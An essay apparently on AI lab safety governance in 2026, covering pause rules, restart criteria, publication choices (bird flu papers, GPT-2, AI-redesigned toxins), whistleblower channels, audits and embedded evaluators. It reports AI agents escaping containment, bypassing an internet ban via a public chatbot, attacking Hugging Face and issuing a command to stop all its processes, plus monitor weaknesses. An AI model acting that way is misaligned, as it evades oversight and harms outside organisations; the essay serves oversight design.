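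The 20% is relative to the computing used by the monitored work, not to all the company's computing. If the monitored work used 40% of a laboratory's computing power, monitoring would add about 8% to the total. The added computing also varies widely by type of work.

Under the 30-minute limit on pausing, staff now need a reason to let the test continue, whereas on 27 June they apparently needed a reason to stop it.

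OpenAI bans live internet access during frontier training. Under the changes it announced in August, high-risk work may use only a stored copy of web pages, but other research can still get live access case by case.

On 20 September an agent bypassed the ban. It had a search task and no live internet access, but it reached a public chatbot. It asked a test question about the capital of France, then sent 18 more questions, 14 of which included clues from its task. The incident tested the new rules while causing little harm. The timings come from OpenAI, as reported in Business Today and Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

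| Step | August rule | 20 September |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Within 30 minutes | Within 15 minutes |
| Human review | No separate limit | 3 minutes after the alert |
| Pause | If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false | About 2.5 hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert |

OpenAI detected the problem quickly but was slow to stop it. Staff had expected the run to stop automatically, and when it did not, they were unsure whether it should have. If the alert belonged to the most serious class, as unauthorised internet access surely should, the company paused the run about two hours later than its own standard required. Nolan had described the pause under the August rules as automatic, but in OpenAI's account it depended on people deciding to act.

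Anthropic built a tool that acts without waiting for human approval. According to Nolan, it scans a model's actions, blocks anything that looks like an attempt to escape or exploit the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It will sometimes end a harmless task by mistake, but the loss is usually small. A laboratory can keep it small by stopping only the agent concerned and letting people decide whether to stop the whole run.

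Pausing the agents within an hour of detection would have been fast enough in July. When OpenAI replayed the recorded activity with its new monitoring in place, the first alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI had studied the incident to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour, so the replay is weak evidence that they would catch other kinds. A model could also do damage within minutes, for instance by sending out a file that nobody can recall. Only containment or an automatic block would help against harms like that.

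### Who may stop the work

Anyone who sees a problem should be able to stop the work, including the most junior person on call at night. Restarting it, like approving it in the first place, should require a decision by more senior people outside the project. Under OpenAI's August rules, staff who receive a page may end the experiment. The company is also working on software that would end an experiment if nobody answers the page, and has promised clearer rules on who can approve a restart.

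People with permission to stop a model also need a way to do it. OpenAI began stopping the July test on 19 July and reported that all work with that family of research models was shut down by 23 July. On 29 July it found one more version still running. A laboratory should therefore keep an up-to-date list of every running copy of a dangerous model and rehearse shutting them all down before it needs to.

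#### Reporting without blame

An engineer who stops an expensive run over a false alarm may expect trouble from colleagues, and one who caused a leak may hope nobody finds out. Under blame-free reporting, the laboratory does not punish people for honest mistakes they report promptly or for stopping work in good faith. Aviation has used a version of this since the 1970s. American pilots who report an unintentional rule violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, and the authorities learn about near misses that would otherwise stay secret.

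Protection for people who report incidents should not cover recklessness or concealment, or it would shield the people to whom the rules most need to apply. A laboratory that wants reports should also reward managers for how quickly their teams report and respond to incidents, not for having few of them.

The OpenAI team that saw the problem in May may not have known whom to tell, or may not have realised that it mattered. Fear of blame may have had nothing to do with the missed warnings. In that case, a list of events that staff must always report would have helped more than a promise not to punish them. OpenAI is now writing such a list, with a required response for each level of severity.

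The same incentive affects whole companies. Wijk and colleagues knew that treating OpenAI harshly could discourage other developers from inviting investigators in. They acknowledge that this influenced some of their editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Companies may disclose more when they expect fair treatment, but the public then has to wonder how much the investigators softened their report.

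### What to show before work resumes

OpenAI's restart on 7 July is a good example of what to avoid. The company repaired the faults it knew about within two days and had the agents online again the next day, although the people in charge did not yet understand what the agents had been doing.

OpenAI set more demanding conditions for its later restarts.

| Pause | What stopped | What had to happen before it resumed |
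|---|---|---|
| After failures in internal use of the long-task model | Staff access to the model | New tests, further training and better monitoring |
| From 20 July | Frontier models in research that could run code or use tools with possible internet access | A separate review of each piece of work |
| Announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on models intended for deployment, for two weeks | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
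| Announced 18 August | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller runs that gave more evidence of alignment |
| After 20 September | All other training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Proof that the gap was closed, and further attempts to break in |

OpenAI tested new safeguards for its long-task model by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and the company judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop, and it did no harm only because the command timed out. A laboratory should rate such an action by the harm it could have done, because a similar command may run to completion next time.

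After the September incident, OpenAI also decided never to resume training the model involved, even though the reward system had correctly penalised the behaviour. If a model does something forbidden despite being penalised for it, the laboratory can't assume that more of the same training will solve the problem.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outsiders to establish whether a company's planned fixes address the root causes, and acknowledges that a full inquiry could take weeks or months. Few companies would halt everything for that long. A company could instead resume harmless work early and keep the activity that caused the incident paused until the inquiry ends. OpenAI did something like this in August, when it moved safety and alignment work to more secure environments first and left many other Astra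 projects paused.

The committee's approval of a restart should name the cause of the problem, the repair, and the person who tested the repair by trying to defeat it. Someone other than the builder of the repair should do this test. Staff should also look for the same weakness in other projects. If nobody has found the cause, the restarted work needs tighter limits than it had before.

### The complaint that the pauses are ad hoc

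Anthropic said at the end of August that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. It had also, starting in April, moved about 150 product engineers to security work, and it had cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, told Nolan that the two companies' pauses were a good first step but that the industry needs predictable pacing that others can verify, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". He also thought serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

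The complaint is mostly fair. Both companies stopped after their models had already attacked somebody. OpenAI has not explained why its August pause lasted two weeks, so an outsider could not have predicted when it would end. Competitors and customers also press a company to resume, and managers can easily change a date they chose during a crisis.

thezvi makes a related criticism in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*. A company that keeps patching the latest problem is "sitting on a time bomb", because each patch removes the failures that people can see and may leave the tendency behind them. The events of September are some support for this. OpenAI had spent two months strengthening its isolation after the July attack, and a model still found a way out.

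One of the slowdowns did follow a rule written in advance. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the Critical threshold, whether or not the company plans to release it. On 7 August, before Astra had attacked anyone, OpenAI said that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in the model, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports.

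No laboratory can list every kind of incident in advance, so some pauses will always be improvised. But unauthorised internet access and attacks on other organisations are easy to foresee. A laboratory could publish its response to each before the next test begins, including what work would stop, who would investigate and what evidence would end the pause. Outsiders could then compare what the laboratory did with what it had promised.

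## Deciding what to publish

Most projects produce several things, such as a paper, code, data and a trained model, or a finding, a method and a gene sequence. The laboratory can decide separately who should see each one.

A laboratory can publish withheld work later, but it cannot undo publication. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, recommends that laboratories consider this difference when they are unsure whether to publish. The advantage of withholding may not last, though, because secrets leak and other groups make the same discoveries.

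### Between full publication and silence

| Choice | What it protects against | What it costs science |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Attacks before defences are ready | Others cannot build on the work, and the authors may lose credit to a rival |
| Redaction of a few details | Copying by people who cannot work out the missing parts | Readers cannot fully check the result |
| Results without methods | Copying, while still warning people of the danger | Readers have to take the finding on trust |
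| Access for vetted readers | Use by strangers with no good reason to see the material | Somebody must vet applicants for years, and may turn away good researchers with few connections |
| Staged release | Harm from the full version before anyone has studied a weaker one | Outsiders work with inferior versions for months |
| Private warning | Attacks before the owner of a weakness can repair it | The public stays ignorant of a risk, and the owner may do nothing |

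Laboratories can combine these choices. Wasil and colleagues describe scientists who discovered a new strain of a highly lethal nerve toxin in 2012. The scientists left its genetic sequence out of their first paper but shared the sequence with colleagues who could help develop an antitoxin. Few people needed it, and the scientists could probably judge for themselves whom to trust.

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation that brings together companies, universities and other groups, suggests delaying publication until defences are ready, until a date announced in advance, or until an event such as a rival's plan to publish. Outsiders can easily check whether a laboratory has kept to a date, but defences may not be ready by then.

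In computer security, a person who finds a flaw normally tells the software's maker before telling the public. This works less well for AI because there is often no maker to tell. The Partnership on AI gives the example of a method for making realistic fake video, which exploits a weakness in human vision that no company can repair. The discoverer could privately warn people who build tools to detect fake video, but anyone can claim to be building such a tool.

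### Deciding before there is anything to publish

In March 2019 the Partnership on AI and OpenAI held a dinner at which guests acted as the review panel of an imaginary company, deciding whether to publish inventions such as software that finds security flaws automatically. Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley report in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* that many guests thought misuse was easiest to prevent at the design stage. If the harm is foreseeable, it may be better not to start a project than to spend money on it and then suppress the result. Several guests also said that large AI projects are hard to keep secret, and that a leak can force a laboratory to decide before it is ready.

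By the end of a project, researchers have worked on it for months or years, and their next job or grant may depend on the paper. Each week of review increases the risk that someone else will publish first. Wasil and colleagues suggest storing sensitive findings in a private repository that records the date, so that researchers can later prove they were first. This protects their claim to the discovery but does little for a young scientist whose prospective employer cannot read the work.

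A review committee should approve a publication plan along with the project. The plan should name the parts that the laboratory expects to withhold, the people who will see the results first, and the findings that would lead the committee to reconsider the plan. The laboratory can then check the plan against its funder's terms, since some grants require open publication of everything. It can also avoid giving the project to a doctoral student who needs a public thesis.

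### The two influenza papers

Nobody had made such a plan for the bird flu experiments. Ron Fouchier had already submitted his paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka his to *Nature*, when the US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) for advice in autumn 2011. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, the board had no legal authority to stop or change the papers.

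The board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It also wanted the authors to explain the benefits of the work and their safety precautions. In December, the health department sent these recommendations to the authors and editors as a request. The National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints the board's explanation, in which members called the recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences. They wanted the world to know that H5N1 could adapt to spread among mammals, but they feared that a person, group or government could use the details to make a weapon.

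The recommendation depended on getting the missing details to people with a good use for them, such as health officials watching for the same mutations in wild viruses. The government promised to build a secure system for this. In February 2012 the World Health Organization brought 22 participants to Geneva, including people directly involved in the research and representatives of countries where the virus was circulating. They asked who would decide on access, how to send the information safely and whether it would stay confidential, and found no system that anyone could set up quickly. Some pointed out that the methods were not new, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out what the journals had removed. The group agreed that redaction would not work for these two papers. It preferred full publication, but only after a safety review and an effort to explain the work to the public.

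Export law made controlled access even harder. CIDRAP News' *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* reports that US and Dutch limits on sending sensitive information abroad were among the obstacles cited.

The board met again on 29 and 30 March. By then it had revised manuscripts, unpublished data from the field and a classified briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and a vote of 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific corrections. The majority gave several reasons:

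- The mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air between ferrets.
- New evidence from the field suggested that knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for a pandemic.
- If the United States seemed to be hiding useful health information, other countries might cooperate less.

The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would still directly help someone misuse the work. In their view, his altered viruses spread through the air and seemed as harmful as the original strain. They also doubted that publication would bring quick benefits, because existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible flu virus before it spread.

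Participants explain the reversal differently. Kawaoka told Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* that he thought the board had come to understand the work's value for public health. Ken Berns, a member of the board, says in *One Study, Two Paths* that redaction was unworkable because there was no good way to share the details internationally and no agency would take on the job. Both accounts may be true, but if Berns is right, some of the majority voted to publish information they might have restricted if there had been a way to do it. The board's findings partly support him, since the board described a system for controlled access as a critical need.

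In April the government accepted the new advice. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The government had released a policy in March that required regular reviews of federally funded research with certain dangerous pathogens. The board welcomed the policy because it wanted institutions to identify such problems early in the research, before there was a manuscript.

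### GPT-2

OpenAI had much more control over its own case because it owned the model and could decide when to release it. GPT-2, a language model trained on eight million web pages, could often continue a passage coherently for a page or more. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. The company feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abuse and spam. It published a paper and a much smaller version of the model but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code.

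OpenAI knew that other researchers could rebuild GPT-2, but it hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the implications of such models. It called its decision to withhold the full model an experiment and was not sure that it was right. In May it adopted a staged release, and over the following months it published larger versions, which had more parameters (the values adjusted during training).

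| Month in 2019 | Largest public version | Share of full size | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | 8% | Concern about misuse of the full model |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Many others could already train a model of this ability |
| August | 774 million | 50% | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | No strong evidence of misuse so far |

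Between stages, OpenAI gave the larger versions to outside partners to study. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text out of 10. The score rose from 6.07 for the May version to 6.72 for the August version, but only to 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI said this small final increase made it more inclined to release the full model. The comparison was useful because smaller versions were already public, so by November the company only had to judge how much more harm the full model would add.

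However, a terrorism research centre showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI had estimated in August that a working detection system would probably need at least 99.9% accuracy, but its own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text. The company released the model anyway. Others had released larger models since August, and OpenAI wanted to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

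Opinion was divided at the time over OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that AI research can only progress sustainably if people consider how others might misuse a model. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) set out a case for release, partly because its author believed that side had received too little careful thought. Critics also complained that the model was easy to copy and that withholding it slowed work on countermeasures. OpenAI's own report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), was more positive. According to MIT Technology Review's summary, it found both the staged release and the partnerships worth repeating.

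OpenAI later changed its view of the GPT-2 release, which *How we think about safety and alignment* uses as an example of "outsized caution" relative to a system's apparent power. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and later led the company's policy research, objected in March 2025. According to Wccftech's *Former OpenAI Policy Lead Accuses The Company Of Altering Its AI Safety*, he argued that the release had been gradual and responsible, and that security experts had appreciated the caution. Fortune (2025) reports that he worried more broadly that OpenAI was moving towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

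Brundage has the better argument about the decision itself. OpenAI could not have known in February 2019 that GPT-2 would appear harmless, so that outcome does not show that the caution was a mistake. It also does not show that staging prevented any harm, since several groups could have misused their own copies and apparently did not. Staging had a fairly small downside, a nine-month delay for one model. It would be much less safe for a model whose dangerous abilities appear only at full size, because the smaller versions would give no warning.

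### AI-designed proteins and managed access

In October 2025 Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and their colleagues, a team led by Microsoft researchers, published *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* in *Science*. The paper came with the kind of controlled access the flu board had wanted. It concerns companies that make DNA to order. Many of them use software to compare each order with known dangerous sequences, so that nobody can simply buy the gene for a toxin.

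The team used freely available AI tools to redesign 72 dangerous proteins, producing tens of thousands of variants. They aimed to change each protein's sequence while keeping the structure that makes it work. Screening software missed many of the variants. The team did not make any of the variants, so they could not say how many would have been harmful.

Before publishing, the team privately warned the people who could fix the problem, including makers of screening software and companies that sell DNA. Developers then updated their tools, which afterwards caught on average about 97% of the variants the team thought most likely to work. Private warning suited this case because screening software, unlike human vision, has owners who can repair it.

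The published paper describes the weakness and the repair, but the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit based in Switzerland, holds the sensitive data and code. IBBIS divides this material into tiers by hazard and checks who applicants are and why they want it. Successful applicants must sign an agreement on its use. Microsoft gave IBBIS money to maintain the service long term, and the arrangement includes a way to release material that is no longer dangerous.

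In 2012 no agency would take on this work. The protein team found an organisation that would, and helped pay for it. A laboratory can make such an arrangement while it is still planning a project. But the protection is limited. The design tools are public, so a skilled attacker could repeat much of the work without going to IBBIS. The updated software still misses some variants, and some companies may sell DNA without screening it. Managed access mainly stops people who could use a ready-made set of disguised toxins but could not produce one themselves. It also makes the full result harder for other scientists to check, because they must first satisfy IBBIS.

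### What the Partnership on AI recommends

Few laboratories can set up an arrangement like this for every awkward paper, so most need simpler habits. The Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) made six recommendations after two years of workshops that followed the GPT-2 release.

Researchers should report more in their papers, including what is new, why they did the work, what its consequences might be and how much computing power it took. Knowing the computing power helps readers judge how easily an attacker could copy the result. Researchers should also discuss consequences with colleagues throughout a project.

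Research leaders should review possible consequences early and praise people who point out risks. Otherwise researchers may stay silent for fear of losing a grant or a publication.

Conferences and journals should have reviewers judge how well authors have thought about consequences. In a separate process, experts from several fields should then decide whether a paper is too dangerous to publish as it stands. They could ask for redactions, a staged release or restricted access to the code.

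Some conferences require authors to submit impact statements with their papers. If reviewers reject papers because of the risks described in these statements, authors will learn to describe fewer. The Partnership on AI therefore wants reviewers to reward frank discussion of risks, and a separate panel to assess the danger by looking beyond what the authors admit.

It also lists ways its advice could go wrong. A thorough discussion of misuse may give criminals a plan, in which case the authors could show the discussion to reviewers but leave it out of the published paper. Because important papers need a longer discussion, authors might play down the importance of their work. That seems unlikely to be common, since most authors want to claim as much as they can. The greater danger is probably a false sense of security, as with the NeurIPS statements.

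### Secrecy by default and the case for openness

Some AI safety groups start from the opposite assumption and publish only when they have a reason to. In November 2018 Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit in California, announced that most of its new results would stay internal unless it explicitly decided to release them. MIRI worried that its work could help others build powerful AI before anyone knew how to make it safe. It also expected researchers to think more freely if they did not have to consider whether each idea was safe to share.

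Wasil and colleagues describe another AI laboratory that sorts information into three classes. Secret information goes only to named people, private information to a defined group, and public information to anyone. Staff learn only what they need for their work. Larger companies also withhold some information. Anthropic said in 2023 that it rarely published research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up AI progress.

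The argument for secrecy is that open publication helps careless groups as much as careful ones. Wasil and colleagues argue that even if 90% of the groups building advanced AI are careful, the other 10% may be the most likely to build and release a dangerous system. They accept that secrecy also concentrates power in the leading companies, which is undesirable if those companies are irresponsible.

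A committee should consider the practical benefits of openness before it restricts publication. Other researchers can repeat a published experiment and find its mistakes. Defenders can prepare, as the makers of screening software did once they knew about the redesigned proteins. Outsiders can challenge assumptions that everyone inside a laboratory shares, which MIRI's policy of keeping research private made harder. The institute said in 2020 that its private research had made less progress than it had hoped, and outsiders could not judge whether their criticism would have helped.

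The flu dispute is also evidence that outside scrutiny helps. When the board first read the two papers, it thought they would let others make a dangerous airborne virus. Most members changed their minds after the researchers answered questions and revised the manuscripts. A committee that kept the papers secret from the start would have had less chance to find out whether its first reading was wrong.

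A laboratory can get some of these benefits without publishing everything. Wasil and colleagues suggest letting safety researchers query or adapt a model without giving them the model itself. For written research, NSABB sensibly favours open publication unless someone could directly misuse the information to cause significant harm soon, or the risk is so great that no benefit could justify it. Under this rule, the laboratory has to identify the harmful use before it withholds anything.

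### When a company reviews its critics

A company may also have commercial reasons for keeping research private. OpenAI cited both competition and safety when it left GPT-4's size and training method out of its 2023 report, so readers could not tell which mattered more. The Partnership on AI warns that a company can protect its intellectual property while claiming to publish responsibly. Review before publication also gives managers a chance to stop criticism of the company's products.

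Google faced this accusation in 2020. Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, had written a paper with colleagues and outside academics on the risks of large language models, which Google was using in its search engine. The paper discussed the models' energy use, the prejudices they learn from the internet and their ability to mislead people with fluent text. Google told the authors to withdraw it or remove its employees' names. Gebru asked who had reviewed the paper and what they had said. She wrote that if Google did not meet her conditions, she would agree on a date to leave. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says she had not resigned and that Google fired her.

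Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, said the paper went to internal review a day before its deadline, although the company required two weeks. He said reviewers found that it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru saw the decision as censorship and part of a wider failure to listen to people from under-represented groups. Some current and former Google researchers said internal reviewers normally looked for confidential information and did not judge whether a paper cited enough recent work. Thousands of people inside and outside Google signed a letter of protest. Later that month, Reuters reported that the company had added a review for "sensitive topics" and had asked some authors to adopt a more positive tone.

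Even if Dean was right about the gaps in the paper, Google could still have treated Gebru unfairly, because reviewers can find a real fault and still apply a stricter standard when their employer dislikes the conclusion. To show that it had been fair, Google would have needed evidence that it stopped other late papers with similar gaps, including papers that praised its products. Google also offered to let the paper appear without its employees' names, which would not have corrected any of the faults Dean described. This suggests that the company's main concern was its association with the work. The paper appeared at a conference in March 2021 with Gebru's name on it.

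Google did not claim that the paper was dangerous. A committee that reviews dangerous research should consider only hazardous details, not whether a paper embarrasses the company. When it asks for a change, it should tell the authors in writing which passage is the problem and what harm it could cause. The authors should be able to appeal to a committee member from outside the company. The journal can handle questions about scientific quality.

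The Partnership on AI suggests that authors could disclose any edits their company made, though it acknowledges this would be hard to enforce. Authors could state that the company removed a hazardous method, without describing the method itself. Readers would then know something was missing, and the outside member could confirm that the company had not removed a criticism instead.

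## How staff and outsiders can check the process

To tell whether a safety committee works, people outside it need records of what it has done, and someone other than its members has to check those records. A charter, members and regular meetings are not enough evidence, because a committee that changes nothing can have them too.

### Records that show whether review works

A laboratory can keep the most useful figures on a single page. Each can mislead if people read it alone.

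| Figure | How it can mislead | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Projects screened | The count leaves out projects that nobody submitted | A list of everything that used the laboratory's computers or equipment |
| Projects changed | Teams may reword a proposal and do the same work | The first and final designs |
| Projects refused | Zero may mean a weak committee, or one that changes projects early | Projects changed or withdrawn |
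| Decisions overruled, and by whom | Zero may mean that members avoid decisions managers would reject | Private interviews with members |
| Time taken | A quick approval may be careless, or the team may have prepared well | The project's level of risk |
| Conditions later found broken | Zero may mean that nobody looked | The number of conditions checked |

Outsiders can learn little about a review process from the number of refusals, though they tend to ask about it first. Stanford's panel supported all 41 proposals in its first year, yet some researchers redesigned their projects because of the panel's review. A laboratory should keep the first version of every proposal so that someone outside the team and the committee can record whether each later change affected the work or only the wording.

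The number of broken conditions is more informative, provided somebody checks for them. Suppose a committee approves 30 projects in a year with three conditions each, and a checker picks 20 of the 90 conditions at random and finds two broken. The best estimate is that nine of the 90 are broken, though the sample is so small that the true number could plausibly be anywhere from two to nearly 30. This estimate is still more useful than a statement that the laboratory knows of no breaches, which would also be true if it had never checked.

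Safeguards can fail for a long time before anyone notices. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had missed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content. A company that admits such a failure looks worse than one that never checked for one. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi nevertheless took the company's disclosures as a moderately good sign, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected to hear about all of them.

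### Channels for staff

Staff often know things that the records leave out. An engineer who thinks a project has broken its conditions needs to be able to tell someone who does not answer to the project's manager, such as a member of the directors' safety committee. Anonymous reporting helps, but in a team of six the details of a report may reveal who made it. The reporting system should let an investigator ask follow-up questions without learning the person's name, and should tell the person what happened next.

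Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must update the reporter every month and share reports with their officers and directors every quarter, except with any officer or director the report accuses. Developers may not use a contract to stop covered employees from reporting to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate, or punish them for doing so. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

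The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so a contractor or an engineer on another team would have to rely on more general whistleblower law. What they report must concern a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. An OpenAI employee who saw agents reach the internet in May 2026 would have had to argue that this showed a risk of harm on that scale.

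Under its Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025, Anthropic let staff report breaches anonymously and promised to protect them from retaliation. It also promised that no non-disparagement clause would stop people from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause existed. OpenAI stopped enforcing such clauses in 2024, after Vox reported that departing employees who refused to sign one could lose shares they had already earned.

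A laboratory needs confidentiality agreements because its staff know trade secrets and sometimes hazardous methods. But an agreement should list what it covers and state that staff may take any safety concern, including its confidential details, to the directors, to regulators and to outside evaluators whom the company has approved.

### The warnings of autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned publicly, writing that his employer and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". The Irish Times reports that colleagues approved in a group chat, where one wrote that Coxon had only said publicly what they had all been saying. Others then spoke under their own names, including Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Nolan reports that more than 1,100 employees of four AI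 companies had earlier signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow frontier development if necessary.

Coxon's account may reveal little about Anthropic's own safeguards. His reported complaint, that AI models were developing faster than companies could control them, included no broken rule or ignored review that an investigator could look up. He described his decision as "mostly a gradual emotional thing". Most of the colleagues who agreed with him did so anonymously, and they may not be typical. His resignation is fair evidence that worry was widespread among people who knew the work, but a laboratory needs more specific reports to find a fault in its review process. SB 53 would not have protected his posts, since it covers reports to officials and people inside the company, but not to the public.

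A few weeks later OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says he was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He says the company told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing.

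Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* adds that OpenAI suspected the three of leaking model designs to an outside safety researcher. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their messages to that person to disappear. The three had been warning colleagues that new designs could make models harder to monitor. OpenAI says the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reports the company's claim that its investigation found a breach beyond what their letter described.

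Outsiders cannot determine whether OpenAI was right. A company may dismiss people who leak its designs, and disappearing messages destroy evidence that could have cleared anyone wrongly accused. But even if OpenAI was right, its silence about the details leaves the remaining staff unsure which conversations with an evaluator could end their careers. SB 53 is little help because it does not protect reports to private evaluators. A laboratory could avoid much of the problem by writing down what staff may share with each evaluator. It could also have an outside director read the evidence before it dismisses anyone who has recently raised a safety concern.

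### Internal audit

An internal audit team tests whether the review process works as the company says. The team reports to the board, and managers should not be able to dismiss its head or cut its budget.

The review committee judges the project, and the auditors check whether the committee saw it and had the right evidence, and whether the team kept to the committee's conditions. Auditors should not help decide on projects, because they would later have to audit their own advice.

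Auditors can pick some approved projects from the committee's files and visit the teams to see whether the work matches the approval. This reveals breaches of the approval conditions but not projects that bypassed the committee. To find those, auditors start from the laboratory's computing bills or its list of running models and check whether each item was approved.

Staff should also test the safeguards by deliberately setting them off. In September 2026 OpenAI's staff expected a training run to stop automatically after an alert, but it did not. A harmless staged alert beforehand might have revealed the problem. Outsiders can run such tests too. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring, and in October METR published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI, carried out with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Both exercises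 found new weaknesses in the companies' defences.

Internal auditors know where to look, but they work for the company and usually own its shares. Their reports are also private, so the public has to trust the directors to act on them.

### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outsiders work inside the company. The Indian Express reports that they would have desks, access badges, company laptops and permissions close to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They would check whether the company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and help assess its finished models and how it trains them. Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would also expand outside access, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

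Publication rights soon became an obstacle in the talks. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". But according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators published. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

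Anthropic gave six employees of METR, an outside evaluator, laptops, office space and access to internal systems, and announced the terms on 15 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the company cannot veto their findings on its risks, incidents and practices. It can remove narrowly defined kinds of information, but METR can publicly object without revealing what they were. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues who work on the same risks.

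OpenAI followed on 16 November by reaching agreements with METR and three other organisations that study AI models: Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table includes SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit with more limited access at Anthropic.

| Company | Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
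| Anthropic | SecureBio | One chapter of the August risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Needs approval to publish |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months; can use what employees say only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Only that run in the first phase |
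| OpenAI | Transluce | The quality and coverage of alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | The internal workings of models in training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

These projects are worth doing, but OpenAI's arrangements fall short of what Altman promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi points out that the evaluators have no access to Slack, where much of the company's discussion takes place, and may talk only to certain people. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, although that was the main purpose of embedding evaluators. The three dismissed researchers also see the agreements as a retreat. OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase, and the second phase should show whether the critics are right.

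#### Who pays

Anthropic will pay directly for an evaluation by Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a laboratory while doing other significant business with it, a condition Accenture would not meet.

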